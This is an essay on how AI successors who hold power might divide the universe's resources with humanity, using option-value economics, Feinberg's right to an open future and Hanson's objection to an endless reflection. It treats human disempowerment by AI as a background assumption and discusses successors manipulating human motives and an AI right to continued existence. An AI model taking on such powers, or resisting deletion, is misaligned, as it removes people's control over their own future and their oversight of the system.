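The argument also depends on timing, because a refuge can improve a decision about the rest of the universe only while that decision is still open. In the Earth-Cosmos Binary, humans draw the boundary and settle what happens outside it in the same agreement, so they do most of their thinking before the refuge exists. In the opening offer, they get the refuge only by giving up their say over everything else, so they could then reason calmly about the rest of the universe but no longer decide what happens to it. The post therefore supports guaranteeing a refuge first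 and deciding the rest later, which is closer to Ord's plan than to a final settlement.

Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that even a perfect refuge would not give humanity a larger share of matter. He expects successors who care about humanity only a little to look after it very well, much as humans might protect a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were safe and took few resources. Once the successors' technology is mature, keeping humans healthy and comfortable takes almost nothing beyond the matter already set aside for them. However well that matter is managed, a small share would limit how far individual minds could grow. In the very distant future, when the stars have burned out, it would also make humanity's civilisation shrink or end sooner than it otherwise would.

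A commenter under *Sanctuary for Humans* also distinguishes "humanity gets to live" from "humanity keeps control of the future". A sanctuary secures humanity's survival but may do nothing to keep it in control of the future.

Nesov and the defenders of a fixed reserve also disagree about what humanity is. For Baum and Owe, preserving humanity means keeping a kind of life within a certain range of conditions. Nesov defines the future of humanity as everything that develops out of present human civilisation, including minds that were never human, and he allows that it may eventually contain few biological humans or none. A well-run solar system would preserve nearly everything that matters about humanity on Baum and Owe's view, but on Nesov's it would preserve only a beginning and rule out most of what could have followed. The long reflection was meant to give people time to choose between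 views like these, so a settlement based on one of them is premature.

### A minimum without a maximum

A refuge reassures people because nobody can take it away, and it can do that without being the most they will ever have. A tenant with a lifetime right to her flat has this security without promising never to move to a larger one. Successors could likewise guarantee humans the solar system permanently and leave open whether they get more. This would remove the gun that *Sanctuary for Humans* describes and avoid the final loss that concerns Nesov.

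A maximum size for the reserve benefits whoever wants to use the rest, because they can be sure that humans will not come back in 800 years to claim a star where billions of minds live. Baum and Owe's political compromise relies on that assurance. People who favour optimisation accept a reserve because everything outside it is theirs, and they would have less reason to accept one that might grow, even if it started at the same size.

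The right to ask for more is also useless if successors have already used everything within reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests preventing this by banning claims on resources beyond the Earth, or by requiring United Nations approval for them. These rules could be temporary, and could take effect only under stated conditions, such as the start of an intelligence explosion (extremely rapid progress in AI) or the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. They would restrict whoever wanted to take the resources, but leave humanity's eventual share undecided. Human governments could adopt them before successors exist, but once successors held power, the rules would work only if the successors chose to respect them.

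Another possibility is to divide up the resources early but let others use them in the meantime. One commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests that people could rent out their share of computing power until they need it. Another asks who would give most of a galaxy to a person who thinks the stars are fake. The reply is that people who are not yet competent to decide should have a limited say at first and keep the option of a larger one, since they have an enormous amount of time to learn. Successors who used a nearby star's light without dismantling the star could likewise pay humanity rent.

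The minimum would be easy to write into an agreement, because "never less than the solar system" is as simple to check as "exactly the solar system". A system could enforce it forever without harming humans. The provision for more is harder to write, because somebody has to decide when humans have reflected enough for a new request to count and how much successors must keep available until then. Successors would reasonably want a limit on that obligation, and humans could accept one without agreeing to a permanent boundary. The right limit depends on what humans might learn by waiting and what successors would lose in the meantime.

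## The economics of irreversible choice

Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem since the 1970s, in which a government has to decide whether to build on wild land. Building destroys the wilderness for good, but if the government waits, it can still build later, when it will know more about what the wilderness is worth. Two papers from 1974 argued that the usual way of making this choice leads to too much building.

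Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Analysts commonly replaced each uncertain benefit with its average and recommended the plan with the highest resulting value. Henry proved that this method produces irreversible decisions too often, even for planners who are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, called the benefit that the method misses *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The "quasi" distinguished it from what was already called option value, which depends on how much people dislike risk and can be negative. Economists now often drop the prefix, and the option value of leaving stars intact is quasi-option value.

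### What averages leave out

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest form of the model. In the first of two periods, a planner either develops the land or leaves it alone. Development is permanent. If she leaves the land alone, she learns at the start of the second period what each use is worth and then chooses again.

Let *D* be the later benefit of developed land and *P* the later benefit of preserved land, both uncertain at first. A planner who will learn before she chooses can expect E[max(*P*, *D*)], the average of whichever benefit turns out to be larger. A planner who will learn nothing can only pick the use with the better average, which gives her max(E[*P*], E[*D*]). The quasi-option value is the difference:

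QOV = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

Quasi-option value is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it and choose as she would have without it. It is zero if nothing she could learn would change her choice. Even when development has the higher average payoff, she should hold off unless developing now brings an immediate gain larger than the quasi-option value.

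Fisher also shows that this quantity equals the value of a firm's option to postpone an investment. Postponing is worth something only if the firm will learn in the meantime, and learning is worth something only if the firm can still change its plans.

Keeping the choice open can be valuable even when preservation has the lower expected benefit. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) work through a partly invented case about a perennial wild relative of corn that grows in a mountain range in Mexico. Breeders might use it to create a cheaper crop than ordinary corn, which is not perennial, but only if its habitat is not cleared. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 per cent chance that preservation brings a future benefit, of up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that development brings one, of up to $7 billion. The expected future benefit is $3.11 billion for development and $0.76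 billion for preservation. Yet the option value is $328 million, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning more later would clear the land for any immediate gain.

### A disputed star system

Humanity's claim to distant stars, like the case for the wild corn, may well come to nothing. Suppose successors want to dismantle a star system that humans might one day want. On a scale that both sides accept, the successors' use is worth 100. Human use has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 300 and is otherwise worth 0, because reflection might reveal something very good to do there. Waiting for the answer loses 10 units of value, whatever the answer is.

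| Decision | Human use would be worth 300 (20%) | Human use would be worth 0 (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to successors now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Give it to humans now | 300 | 0 | 60 |
| Learn first, then decide | 300 − 10 | 100 − 10 | 130 |

Someone who has to decide now should choose the successors, since 100 is more than 60. Someone who learns first can give the system to whichever side has the better use for it, which is worth 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140 on average. The quasi-option value is therefore 140 − 100 = 40. Waiting loses 10 of this, so it is 30 better than deciding now, even though four times out of five it only delays the successors.

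The probability can fall a long way before waiting stops being worthwhile. If human use has a probability *p* of being worth 300, learning improves the result by 200 with probability *p*, so waiting is worthwhile when 200*p* is more than 10, which means when *p* is above 5 per cent. This break-even probability depends on how good human use might be. If the best possible human use were worth 150, the break-even probability would be 20 per cent, and if the best were worth 110 or less, waiting would never be worthwhile.

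The same reasoning can count against humans. Once *p* is above one third, human use has the better average, and a planner who relied on averages would hand the system to humans at once. But if that decision were equally final, waiting would still be better until *p* reached 90 per cent.

All of this assumes a planner who gives everyone's benefits equal weight. In the dispute itself, waiting gains humans 60 on average and loses successors 30, with 10 lost to the delay and an average of 20 to the one-in-five chance of giving up a use worth 100. Successors who cared only about themselves would refuse to wait. Humans could in principle compensate them with 30 and still gain 30, but humans who live on what successors allow them may have nothing to offer.

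### When to stop waiting

A single period of reflection might not settle the question. Suppose instead that each period costs 10 and settles it with probability *q*. An answer is worth 40 on average, so another period is worth 40*q*, and continuing makes sense only while *q* is above 25 per cent. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, similarly advises firms to commit only when waiting costs more than the expected value of the information they would gain.

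This rule partly addresses the worry that a reflection has no natural end. Humans may reflect for as long as they like, but successors no longer have this reason to wait once an answer has become unlikely enough, even if nobody has proved that the question is unanswerable.

People also learn about *q* from failure. Suppose they begin 90 per cent confident that reflection can settle the question, in which case each period has an even chance of doing so, and 10 per cent confident that it never will. The chance of an answer in the first period is then 45 per cent. Each failure makes it more likely that reflection will never settle the question, so the chance for the next period falls to 41, 35, 26 and then 18 per cent. They should give up after the fourth failure, when successors have borne a cost of 40.

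The rule can stop a reflection too early if the work needs long preparation. If the first period were certain to produce no answer and the second were certain to produce one, 40*q* would be zero at the start, but the two periods together would cost 20 and bring in 40. People would then have to compare whole plans instead of looking one period ahead. Moral philosophy might well be like this, which makes the rule hard to enforce. Defenders of a stalled reflection can always say they are still preparing, and they have a motive to believe it because others bear the cost.

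The length of a period matters too. The cost of 10 might correspond to a decade or to a million years, depending on how fast unused resources are lost, which is a question for physics.

### When no finding would change the decision

If the successors' use is instead worth 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the successors should have the system even if human use proves to be worth 300. Choosing after learning the value of human use yields 1,000 on average, and so does choosing now, so the quasi-option value is zero. Humans are just as uncertain as before about what they might do with the star, but their uncertainty no longer affects the decision, and any delay is a pure loss.

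Figures like these are quite possible. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* gives an example in which a given amount of energy supports 120 times as much digital life as human life. On a scale that counts total welfare, humans who went on living as they do now would hardly ever make better use of a star than their successors. They might do much better if reflection led them to become digital minds. But if they then used the star only as well as successors would, the option would be worth nothing, because it would make no difference who had the star. On a common scale of value, the economic argument protects humans only if they might use the star better than their successors would.

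A defender of the claim can reply that humans also want to reflect on the scale itself. The figure of 1,000 comes from a moral theory, which could be wrong. If there were a 5 per cent chance of discovering that human use was better by 500, the option would be worth 25 again. Discoveries that raised the successors' figure would not cancel this out, because they would not change the decision. The reply is reasonable, but it requires comparing amounts of value across rival moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed way of doing that. Without some limit on which theories count, one could also invent a theory that justified waiting for almost anything.

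The claim could also cover only part of the universe. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some of the standard conclusions change when a planner can develop part of the land. Humans might have an excellent use for ten more stars but very little use for the ten billionth. If so, the argument could support a modest reserve even if successors had the better use for most of the universe. The reserve would expand until the option value of one more star fell to the benefit forgone by leaving that star alone. Unlike a static reserve, it would reflect what humans might come to want.

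This argument always depends on comparing uses of resources, so anyone who believes that humans are owed an open future no matter how well others could use those resources needs a different argument.

### Could successors give the stars back?

If successors could return a star system easily, they might as well start using it at once. Let *R* be the cost of returning it, including the loss of anything they have built there. Immediate use then yields 140 − 0.2*R* on average, since nobody pays for a delay and there is a one-in-five chance that the successors have to give the system back. Waiting yields 130. So waiting is better only if *R* is more than 50, which is half of what the system is worth to the successors. (If *R* were above 200, returning the system would never be worthwhile, and the original calculation would apply.)

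In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill gives reasons to expect that early allocations will be hard to reverse. To those who think the effects of anything we do now will fade over millions of years, as the plans of past rulers did, he replies that history could still settle, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it lands in a slot. Past rulers lost control because they died, because they could not choose the next generation's values, and because inventions, rebels or foreign armies overtook them. MacAskill thinks advanced technology might remove each of these causes. People could, for example, check the AI systems that enforce a constitution against a stored copy of the original system, which he compares to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

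Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack. If they are, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely. Owners might sell some or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. If the rule were "finders keepers", the groups strongest when settlement began would hold nearly everything, and an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

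Temporary control can become permanent without anyone planning it. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Successors who borrowed a star system might follow the same path. In the first decade they could leave easily, but after a thousand years *R* could include the homes of billions of minds. A promise to vacate therefore becomes less reliable the longer they stay, unless the agreement also limits what they may build.

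MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. He borrows a broad definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world is locked in once its long-run outcome becomes much less uncertain. This covers a society whose rulers could change course but predictably never will. It also covers successors who could return a star at little loss to themselves but would not. Humans facing such successors would need an enforceable agreement more than a delay.

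A commenter on MacAskill's summary post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better...?*, doubts that one culture could dominate many star systems for long, because light-speed signals would be too slow to stop distant settlements from drifting apart. That is a good objection to permanent uniformity, but it doesn't make the allocation of stars easier to reverse, since scattered successors who no longer answered to a common authority would be harder to recall than united ones. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Anthony DiGiovanni warns that if settlement begins before enough collective moral reflection, the distances between civilisations could make it much harder for them to coordinate on any moral priority.

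### Would later humans choose well?

The value of 40 depends on humans recognising the better use and acting on it. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, have long debated a similar assumption in the argument for preventing extinction so that wiser descendants can decide what to do, and in particular whether to spread through space. Lukas Gloor criticised that argument.

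Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept this reasoning but think it adds little. In their view, later people would hold back from settling space only if they had better values than ours or a better understanding of what settlement would be like, the will to act on moral grounds against strong economic pressure, and enough coordination that nobody set off alone. They would have to pass a threshold in all of these respects, so modest progress would not be enough.

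Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers. They suppose that good and indifferent people are equally likely to control the future, and that two moral views are equally likely to be correct. The first view is mainly concerned with preventing bad things, and the second also values creating good ones.

| Correct moral view | Indifferent people settle space | Good people settle space |
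|---|---|---|
| Mainly preventing bad things | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The average of the four outcomes is −3.75. If good people learn that the first view is correct, they can stay at home, which turns the −10 into 0 and raises the average to −1.25. Indifferent people would go ahead anyway, so the option to stay at home does not prevent the worst outcome, the −100.

Rozendal reaches the same conclusion in a thesis section called *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (2019). The option to change course has value only if later humans are both able and motivated to use it, and, as Gloor also argued, such people would seldom need it.

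This criticism applies less strongly to a reserve of stars. One commenter on the forum post asked for a narrower title, because the argument is about preventing extinction and does not show that keeping options open is useless in general. Humanity's survival makes terrible futures possible, along with the option of avoiding them. But successors who leave some stars alone do not put humans in charge of everything else, so if humans reflect badly, the damage is mostly limited to the reserve and the delay.

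That damage can still outweigh the benefit. Let *r* be the chance that humans claim the disputed system when their use would be better, and *e* the chance that they claim it when their use would be worthless. The net gain from waiting is then 40*r* − 80*e* − 10. Even if *r* is 1, waiting is not worthwhile if *e* is above 37.5 per cent. Mistaken claims count for more than missed ones because human use is four times as likely to be worthless as to be valuable. If humans would claim the system regardless of what they learned, waiting is 50 worse than giving it to the successors at once.

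Humans have a motive to conclude that they need more stars, and successors have the opposite motive, so the option's value depends a good deal on who examines the conclusion. Successors have reason to expect a high *e* if humans alone decide, while *r* may be close to zero if the decision belongs only to successors.

### The successors' own uncertainty

Successors may not know the best use of a star either. If their best known plan is worth 1,000, a better plan would be worth 1,500, and waiting would lose them 100, they should wait for their own sake as long as the chance of finding the better plan is above 20 per cent. This holds even if human use of the star is worth nothing.

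Humans would benefit from this patience, but they couldn't rely on it for long. Successors who thought a thousand times faster might settle their own question in a year and then have no further reason to leave the star alone. They also wouldn't need to hold back everywhere, since they could try their best known plan on one star and apply what they learned to the next.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's model assumes "independent learning", meaning that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. This is plausible for the wild corn, since people will learn its value by studying the plant, not by clearing its habitat. It is less plausible for the future of minds, because people can't learn much about what it is like to live a thousand times faster, or to share a galaxy with beings who do, until somebody tries it. If nobody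 uses any new resources, the reflection may lack the evidence it needs. This supports letting both sides use a few systems early while leaving most untouched.

A more basic difficulty is that keeping options open can look dangerous to someone who already trusts her values. MacAskill observes that declining to lock in one's values may seem reckless, because a fascist regime might take over later. Successors could likewise think it reckless to let a human reserve grow. The theorem that quasi-option value is never negative holds for one decision-maker whose aims stay the same, and who can therefore ignore any information she does not want. It does not apply when a different party will make the later choice, or when her aims may change before then.

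Another commenter on the forum post writes that the argument from option value works best when the options are one's own, and that humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what one would choose. The commenter then imagines AIs that want to turn the universe into paperclips but first pause for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Nobody else would find the pause reassuring. Humanity's long reflection might look much the same to successors who thought human values badly mistaken.

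Successors who are less sure of themselves have more reason to wait. If they think there is a fair chance that humans will notice a moral error they have missed, they can count what they might learn from human reflection among the benefits of delay. They could limit the risk of waiting by making the delay temporary. Forethought's *Better Futures* series discusses ways of keeping options open, including "explicitly temporary commitments". For a disputed star system, such a commitment might expire at the end of each period unless both sides still thought an answer was likely enough to justify renewing it.

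## The right to an open future

The argument from option value protects humans only if they might use a star better than their successors would, whereas a right would protect them even if they never could. Similarly, a man who takes his neighbour's garden wrongs her, even if he enjoys it far more than she did.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg explains in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* that to have a right is to have a claim to something and against someone. Anyone who says that humans have a right against successors must therefore say who holds it, who owes the corresponding duty, what that duty is, and who is wronged if successors breach it. Someone can say that it would be better if the stars stayed available without specifying any of this.

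### Rights held in trust

Feinberg described such a right in his essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Other rights, such as the right to practise a religion of one's choice, belong only to people who can make their own decisions. A small child can't yet exercise these rights, but Feinberg argues that adults must save them for her until she can. He calls a right saved in this way a *right-in-trust*, and he calls all such rights together the right to an open future.

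Adults can violate a right-in-trust years before the child could use it. Joseph Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby. Someone who cut off the baby's legs would violate his right to walk down the public pavement, even though he can't walk yet. *Is selecting better than modifying?*, an article on gene editing, quotes Feinberg's practical rule that irreversible decisions should wait until the child is mature enough to make them.

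A harder case came from Wisconsin, which required children to attend school until sixteen. Amish parents refused to send theirs beyond the eighth grade, when they were thirteen or fourteen, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court sided with the parents. Jenny Murdoch's *Re-defining an Open Future* (2014) describes Feinberg's response. Chief Justice Burger had written that two more years of compulsory schooling would let the state influence, or even determine, a child's religious future. Feinberg thought this missed the point, since the state would be stepping in to let the child determine it herself. He did not say outright that the Court had decided wrongly, but he thought Burger had paid very little attention to the Amish child's interest in choosing an occupation.

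The offer of a comfortable solar system is more like the Amish case than the baby's. The parents meant well and offered their children a good life, and a child who grew up in it might never want another.

### From the child to humanity

Feinberg's argument transfers to humanity as follows.

1. People who have reflected well on the long-term future have a right to choose among the futures open to them.
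2. Humans have not yet reflected in this way, so they can't yet exercise the right.
3. Others can violate it in advance, by removing those futures or by changing humans so that they never want them.
4. Therefore anyone with the power to do either must refrain until humans are ready to choose.

Humanity's successors have a duty to keep its future open because they have the power to settle it. They would breach that duty on the day they made a final settlement, even if nobody missed the lost futures for another 800 years.

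The holder of this right is harder to identify. In the abstract of *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg denies that whole species have rights but accepts that future generations do. On that view, the right belongs to the individual humans who will one day want to choose. But a settlement that reshapes society changes who meets whom and which children are born. Someone born under it in 2800 would probably not have existed otherwise, so it is unclear how the settlement made her worse off. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*.

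Jonathan Kwan (2025), in *Ecological Sustainability*, avoids the problem by giving the right of self-determination to a people, understood as a group that lasts through many generations and remains the same people whichever individuals are born into it. Humanity may not be a people in Kwan's sense, because it has no common government or shared political life, though particular societies would be. The opening offer also weakens the problem. It lets everyone now alive live as long as they like, so some of those who regret the settlement in 800 years could be people who signed it.

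### Three differences between humanity and a child

The law can set an age of majority because billions of children have grown up before. Nobody has watched another civilisation grow up, so nobody knows what a mature one looks like or whether humanity will become one. Feinberg's account of childhood helps a little. As Murdoch explains, he thought that a child becomes self-determining gradually, contributing more to her own development at each stage until her character is largely her own work. Humans could likewise make decisions in stages, perhaps about a few nearby stars long before other galaxies. Somebody would still have to judge when humans were ready for the next stage, and neither side would be impartial.

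The comparison with a child could also give successors too much authority. Feinberg writes that respect for a child's future autonomy "often requires preventing his free choice now". If present humans are children in the relevant sense, successors acting as trustees could forbid them to sign a settlement they wanted, or stop a woman from becoming a digital mind in case she later regretted it.

If present humans are already adults, though, the right faces an objection from Millum, who argues that respecting autonomy means respecting what people decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. Millum concludes that a child's future autonomy can't by itself make it wrong to decide for her today. For the same reason, an adult who understands and accepts the offer can give up her own claim to the stars, but not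 the claims of people who have not been born. The right is therefore most plausible as a limit on what one generation, or its successors, may do to later people.

Parents also have duties that successors may lack. Parents bring a dependent child into the world and take charge of her, whereas successors did not create humanity and, if either side is the parent, it is humanity. Some duties do not depend on guardianship, since even a stranger may not cut off a baby's legs. But Millum points out that the baby would lose a capacity, the ability to walk, and not just access to particular walks. Similarly, the right to own property doesn't entitle anyone to a particular house. Successors would destroy a capacity if they manipulated humans until humans could no longer think for themselves, but settling an unclaimed star would seem only to remove an option.

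That distinction narrows if Nesov is right that the available matter limits how far a mind can grow. Successors who took nearly all of it would then limit what humans could become, as well as where they could go. Successors could also take too much without being humanity's guardians. A newcomer who fences off the only well in a valley wrongs the people who live there, even if nobody owned the well. And if successors have made humans dependent on them, they have taken on some of a guardian's responsibilities, just as a jailer has to feed his prisoners.

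*Eigenism* (2026), a preprint on ethics between humans and AI, relies less on duty. It advises humans to become "safe, generative ancestors" whom their successors will have every reason to remember and protect. This might work better in practice than a duty that successors did not recognise, but it gives humans no claim against them. If successors stopped caring about their ancestors, they would lose their motive to protect humans, and humans could not say on this basis that anyone had wronged them.

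The third difference is that a child is one person, while humanity is billions of people who disagree. Suppose that 60 per cent of the humans in a reserve vote to turn it into a single enormous mind, and 40 per cent want to keep their forests and villages. If the right belongs to humanity as one agent, the majority may exercise it and close off the minority's future. The majority would then be in the position of the parents Feinberg worried about, and successors who enforced "humanity's decision" would be helping the majority.

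### Mills's objection

Claudia Mills criticised Feinberg's right in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003). According to Murdoch, Mills questions whether keeping a child's future open is possible or desirable.

No upbringing can keep all of a child's future open. Millum imagines a father who lives near a religious sect that admits only people baptised as infants. If he doesn't have his daughter baptised, she can never join. It seems absurd to say that he has violated her rights, but he would have done so if she had a right to as many options as possible. Similarly, an Amish child who stays at school until sixteen gains a choice of careers but loses the chance of a wholly Amish upbringing.

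Humanity can't keep every future open either. Energy that people spend on a short period of very fast thought can't also sustain a million years of village life. If humans wait 10,000 years before settling the galaxy, they lose the future in which their grandchildren settle it. The existence of successors already rules out a future in which humans remain the most capable minds. Successors would therefore breach a right to every possible human future whatever they did, even if they never used any stars.

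Even if successors could respect such a right, not everyone would want it. *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* raises two doubts about the idea of an open future: how to tell which of two futures is more open, and whether closing off some choices might be good. For example, a thousand identical solar systems offer more places to live than ten very different ones, but arguably a narrower choice of lives. Humans also have no claim to keep open a future in which they enslave one another.

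The objection defeats what Millum calls the *strong* reading of the right, under which adults must protect every option the grown child could permissibly choose. Two other readings remain. Under the *weak* reading, adults must protect only the child's capacity to decide for herself. Under the *moderate* reading, they must also leave her a reasonable range of options and skills. Feinberg's wording sometimes suggests the strong reading and sometimes the moderate one, as when he writes that a violation closes "certain key options".

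Millum finds the moderate reading plausible but thinks it makes the right useless, because the right itself doesn't determine which options are important enough to protect. In *No right to an open future* (2025), Millum goes further and argues that every justified claim made in the right's name rests on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

Millum's criticism is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the right to work out how many stars humans are owed, because the phrase "open future" doesn't determine whether the answer is ten systems or ten galaxies. The criticism does much less damage to the claim that humans are owed more than the satisfaction of their present wants. That claim could rest entirely on the ordinary interests of future people, including their interest in being able to change their minds, and successors would still wrong them by ignoring it.

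### Freedom for each future person

Andreas Schmidt's *The Freedom of Future People* (2023) offers a way to support the claim without treating humanity as one agent. Schmidt defends *long-term liberalism*, the view that freedom should be a central goal of institutions, policy and social norms, and that we should often be particularly concerned with people's freedom in the distant future. By freedom he means the options a person is actually able to take. This freedom belongs to individuals, so the argument doesn't require knowing what humanity as a whole wants.

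Schmidt's reasons for valuing freedom closely match the case against a static reserve. People change over their lives and underestimate how much they will change, so they need options they don't yet want. Societies have changed so quickly over the past two centuries that future people will probably want very different lives from ours. Like the economists, Schmidt advises against irreversible choices when later people are likely to know more.

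Whether Schmidt's view favours humans over successors depends on which kind of value freedom has. Its *telic* value gives us reason to increase the amount of freedom in the world, and Schmidt gives extra weight to people who have little, but this weighting may not be enough to favour humans. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person's freedom adds its square root to the total. One star could raise a million humans from level 4 to level 9, which adds 1 million. Or it could support ten million new digital minds at level 4, which adds 20 million. Schmidt assumes for this purpose that creating very free people counts in favour of an outcome, and the population estimates he cites include artificial persons. Successors could therefore use this part of his view to justify taking the star.

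Freedom's *deontic* value gives us reason to respect people who set their own ends. Schmidt takes this to require a sufficient level of freedom for every person, including future people, and to forbid severe and unjustified reductions above that level. It gives no reason to create additional free people. Minds that successors have not yet made have no complaint if nobody makes them, but humans who will exist have a complaint if they have too little freedom. This part of long-term liberalism supports humanity's claim much better.

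The right to an open future does not settle conflicts with successors who already exist. Floris (2026) argues that longtermists who believe in rights must treat distant future people as right-holders now, but with weaker rights than present people, other things being equal. If so, a human born in 800 years has a weaker claim to a star than a successor who needs it today. By the same reasoning, a human alive today has a stronger claim than successors who will be born in 800 years.

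Schmidt's view also counts against a reflection that restricts people heavily. He accepts some limits on present freedom for the sake of later people, as in climate policy, but he distrusts promises that a period of repression will lead to freedom. Unfree institutions tend to persist and strengthen themselves. A 10,000-year ban on leaving the solar system or altering one's mind would restrict hundreds of generations, and the authority enforcing it might never lift it.

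### Successors' matching right

If humans have this right because they can reflect and change their aims, then successors who can do the same have it too. Early successors may even resemble children more closely than humanity does. Humans will make them and at first control what they can become, so humans will owe them a guardian's duties before they owe humans anything.

The right to an open future allows humans to give their successors values. Feinberg expected parents to pass on their own values by example and teaching, and Millum notes that adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone. Whether that influence is acceptable depends on how it is done. Humans could therefore train successors to be patient with humanity. But building successors who could never question that patience would do to them what they would do to humans by editing away human ambition.

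*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes a different basic right for AI persons, the right to continue existing. It might include protection from permanent deletion, and governments could override it only to protect an equally compelling right, such as humans' right to safety. The paper calls the content of such a right speculative. The right would also settle little about what kind of future an AI person has. A mind that humans kept running forever but never allowed to grow would continue to exist without an open future, much like humanity in a comfortable static reserve.

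A mutual right to an open future would have roughly these consequences.

| | Could do | Could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Live and deliberate free of manipulation; ask for a larger share; teach successors their values | Make successors unable to revise their aims; keep every unused star empty for as long as they like |
| Successors | Use most resources; grow and pursue their own projects; refuse excessive requests | Remake human motives; irreversibly take everything humans could reach; make a boundary final |

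The mutual right can't simply give each mind an equal share, because successors may be able to copy themselves. Nesov counts about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> reachable stars. If ten billion humans shared them equally with 10<sup>19</sup> successors, the humans would together receive about 400 billion stars. If the successors then multiplied to 10<sup>30</sup>, the human share would fall to four stars. Guaranteeing each side a sufficient amount avoids this, as long as neither side can enlarge its claim by creating more minds. Once both sides have enough, the comparison of uses in the economic argument could decide who gets the rest.

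### A sufficient range of futures

The most defensible version of the right belongs to individual humans, including those not yet born, and holds against anyone with the power to close off their futures. It entitles them to a sufficient range of futures, including ones that differ in kind, and to the means to revise their aims. Humans should be able to go on much as they are, become far greater minds, or live among successors if they want to. They are not entitled to unlimited growth, which no reserve could support.

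The means of revision include accurate information about the alternatives, protection from manipulation, and a procedure for reopening the settlement. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that an AI system that helps people decide may be accurate and fair and still weaken their ability to make consequential choices, if it doesn't preserve the "contestability" and "revisability" through which a future becomes their own.

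The opening offer fails on both counts, because one solar system leaves too little room for far greater minds and the terms are final. Successors could do much better while giving up only a small fraction of what they would lose by leaving the universe untouched. They might reserve a thousand nearby star systems and agree to review the number every thousand years, while using everything else in the meantime. Whether a thousand is enough depends on what those systems would let people become, and the number can't be derived from the right alone.

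This version does not require humanity to reach maturity or to agree on a final answer. It also has no obvious end, because people who have reached a conclusion may want to revise it, and successors would owe them the means to do so as long as humans existed.

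## Robin Hanson's objection that the reflection would never end

If humans may reopen a settlement for as long as they exist, their reflection has no end date. Successors who have to wait may object. The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans should object too, because a society able to hold a long reflection might be unable to end it.

### Six steps to a permanent regime

Hanson made the argument in 2021 against Ord's plan, in which humans hold all the power.

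1. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that society could undo only at enormous cost.
2. To avoid irreversible change for centuries, a society would therefore have to control ordinary choices as well as a few dangerous technologies.
3. This would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing nuclear war or pandemics does. It would amount to world government.
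4. People would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal.
5. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt to end it.
6. The regime might therefore last forever.

Hanson calls the last step a real possibility, not a certainty.

The growth of car-dependent suburbs illustrates the first step. Millions of people bought cars, shops moved to where drivers could park, and within about fifty years an adult without a car could hardly live in many suburbs, though nobody had decided that this should happen. People could go back to trams, but only by rebuilding the suburbs. To prevent this kind of irreversible change, a government would have had to control how many people bought cars.

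The fourth step is less certain. For most of history people lived in societies that changed little within a lifetime, which suggests that humans can get used to stasis. But people do not always come to like the restrictions they live under. In *the long reflection as the great stagnation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Larks (2022) notes that communist regimes had to keep their people in at gunpoint. Those people knew that people in other countries lived differently, but in a worldwide reflection there would be no other country to compare with or flee to.

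Outsiders also matter in a later version of Hanson's argument, *this time is always different* (2026), which discusses proposals to pause AI development. He says that people have blocked big changes before and outside forces have later unblocked them, but no committee has ever waited until a change seemed good and then allowed it. Committees, he writes, have typically "just blocked change indefinitely".

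This is too strong as a general rule. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, and the following year a conference at Asilomar in California let most of them resume under safety guidelines. Drug regulators keep new medicines off the market only until trials show that they are safe and effective. But these bodies dealt with narrow questions on which evidence could accumulate, and researchers and companies were pressing them for an answer. Humans in a long reflection would have no comparable test of whether they had thought enough. If successors existed, though, they would press for an answer, and they would also be an outside force of the kind that has unblocked change before. Hanson's permanent regime is therefore most likely if there are no successors, or if successors have promised to wait for as long as humans ask.

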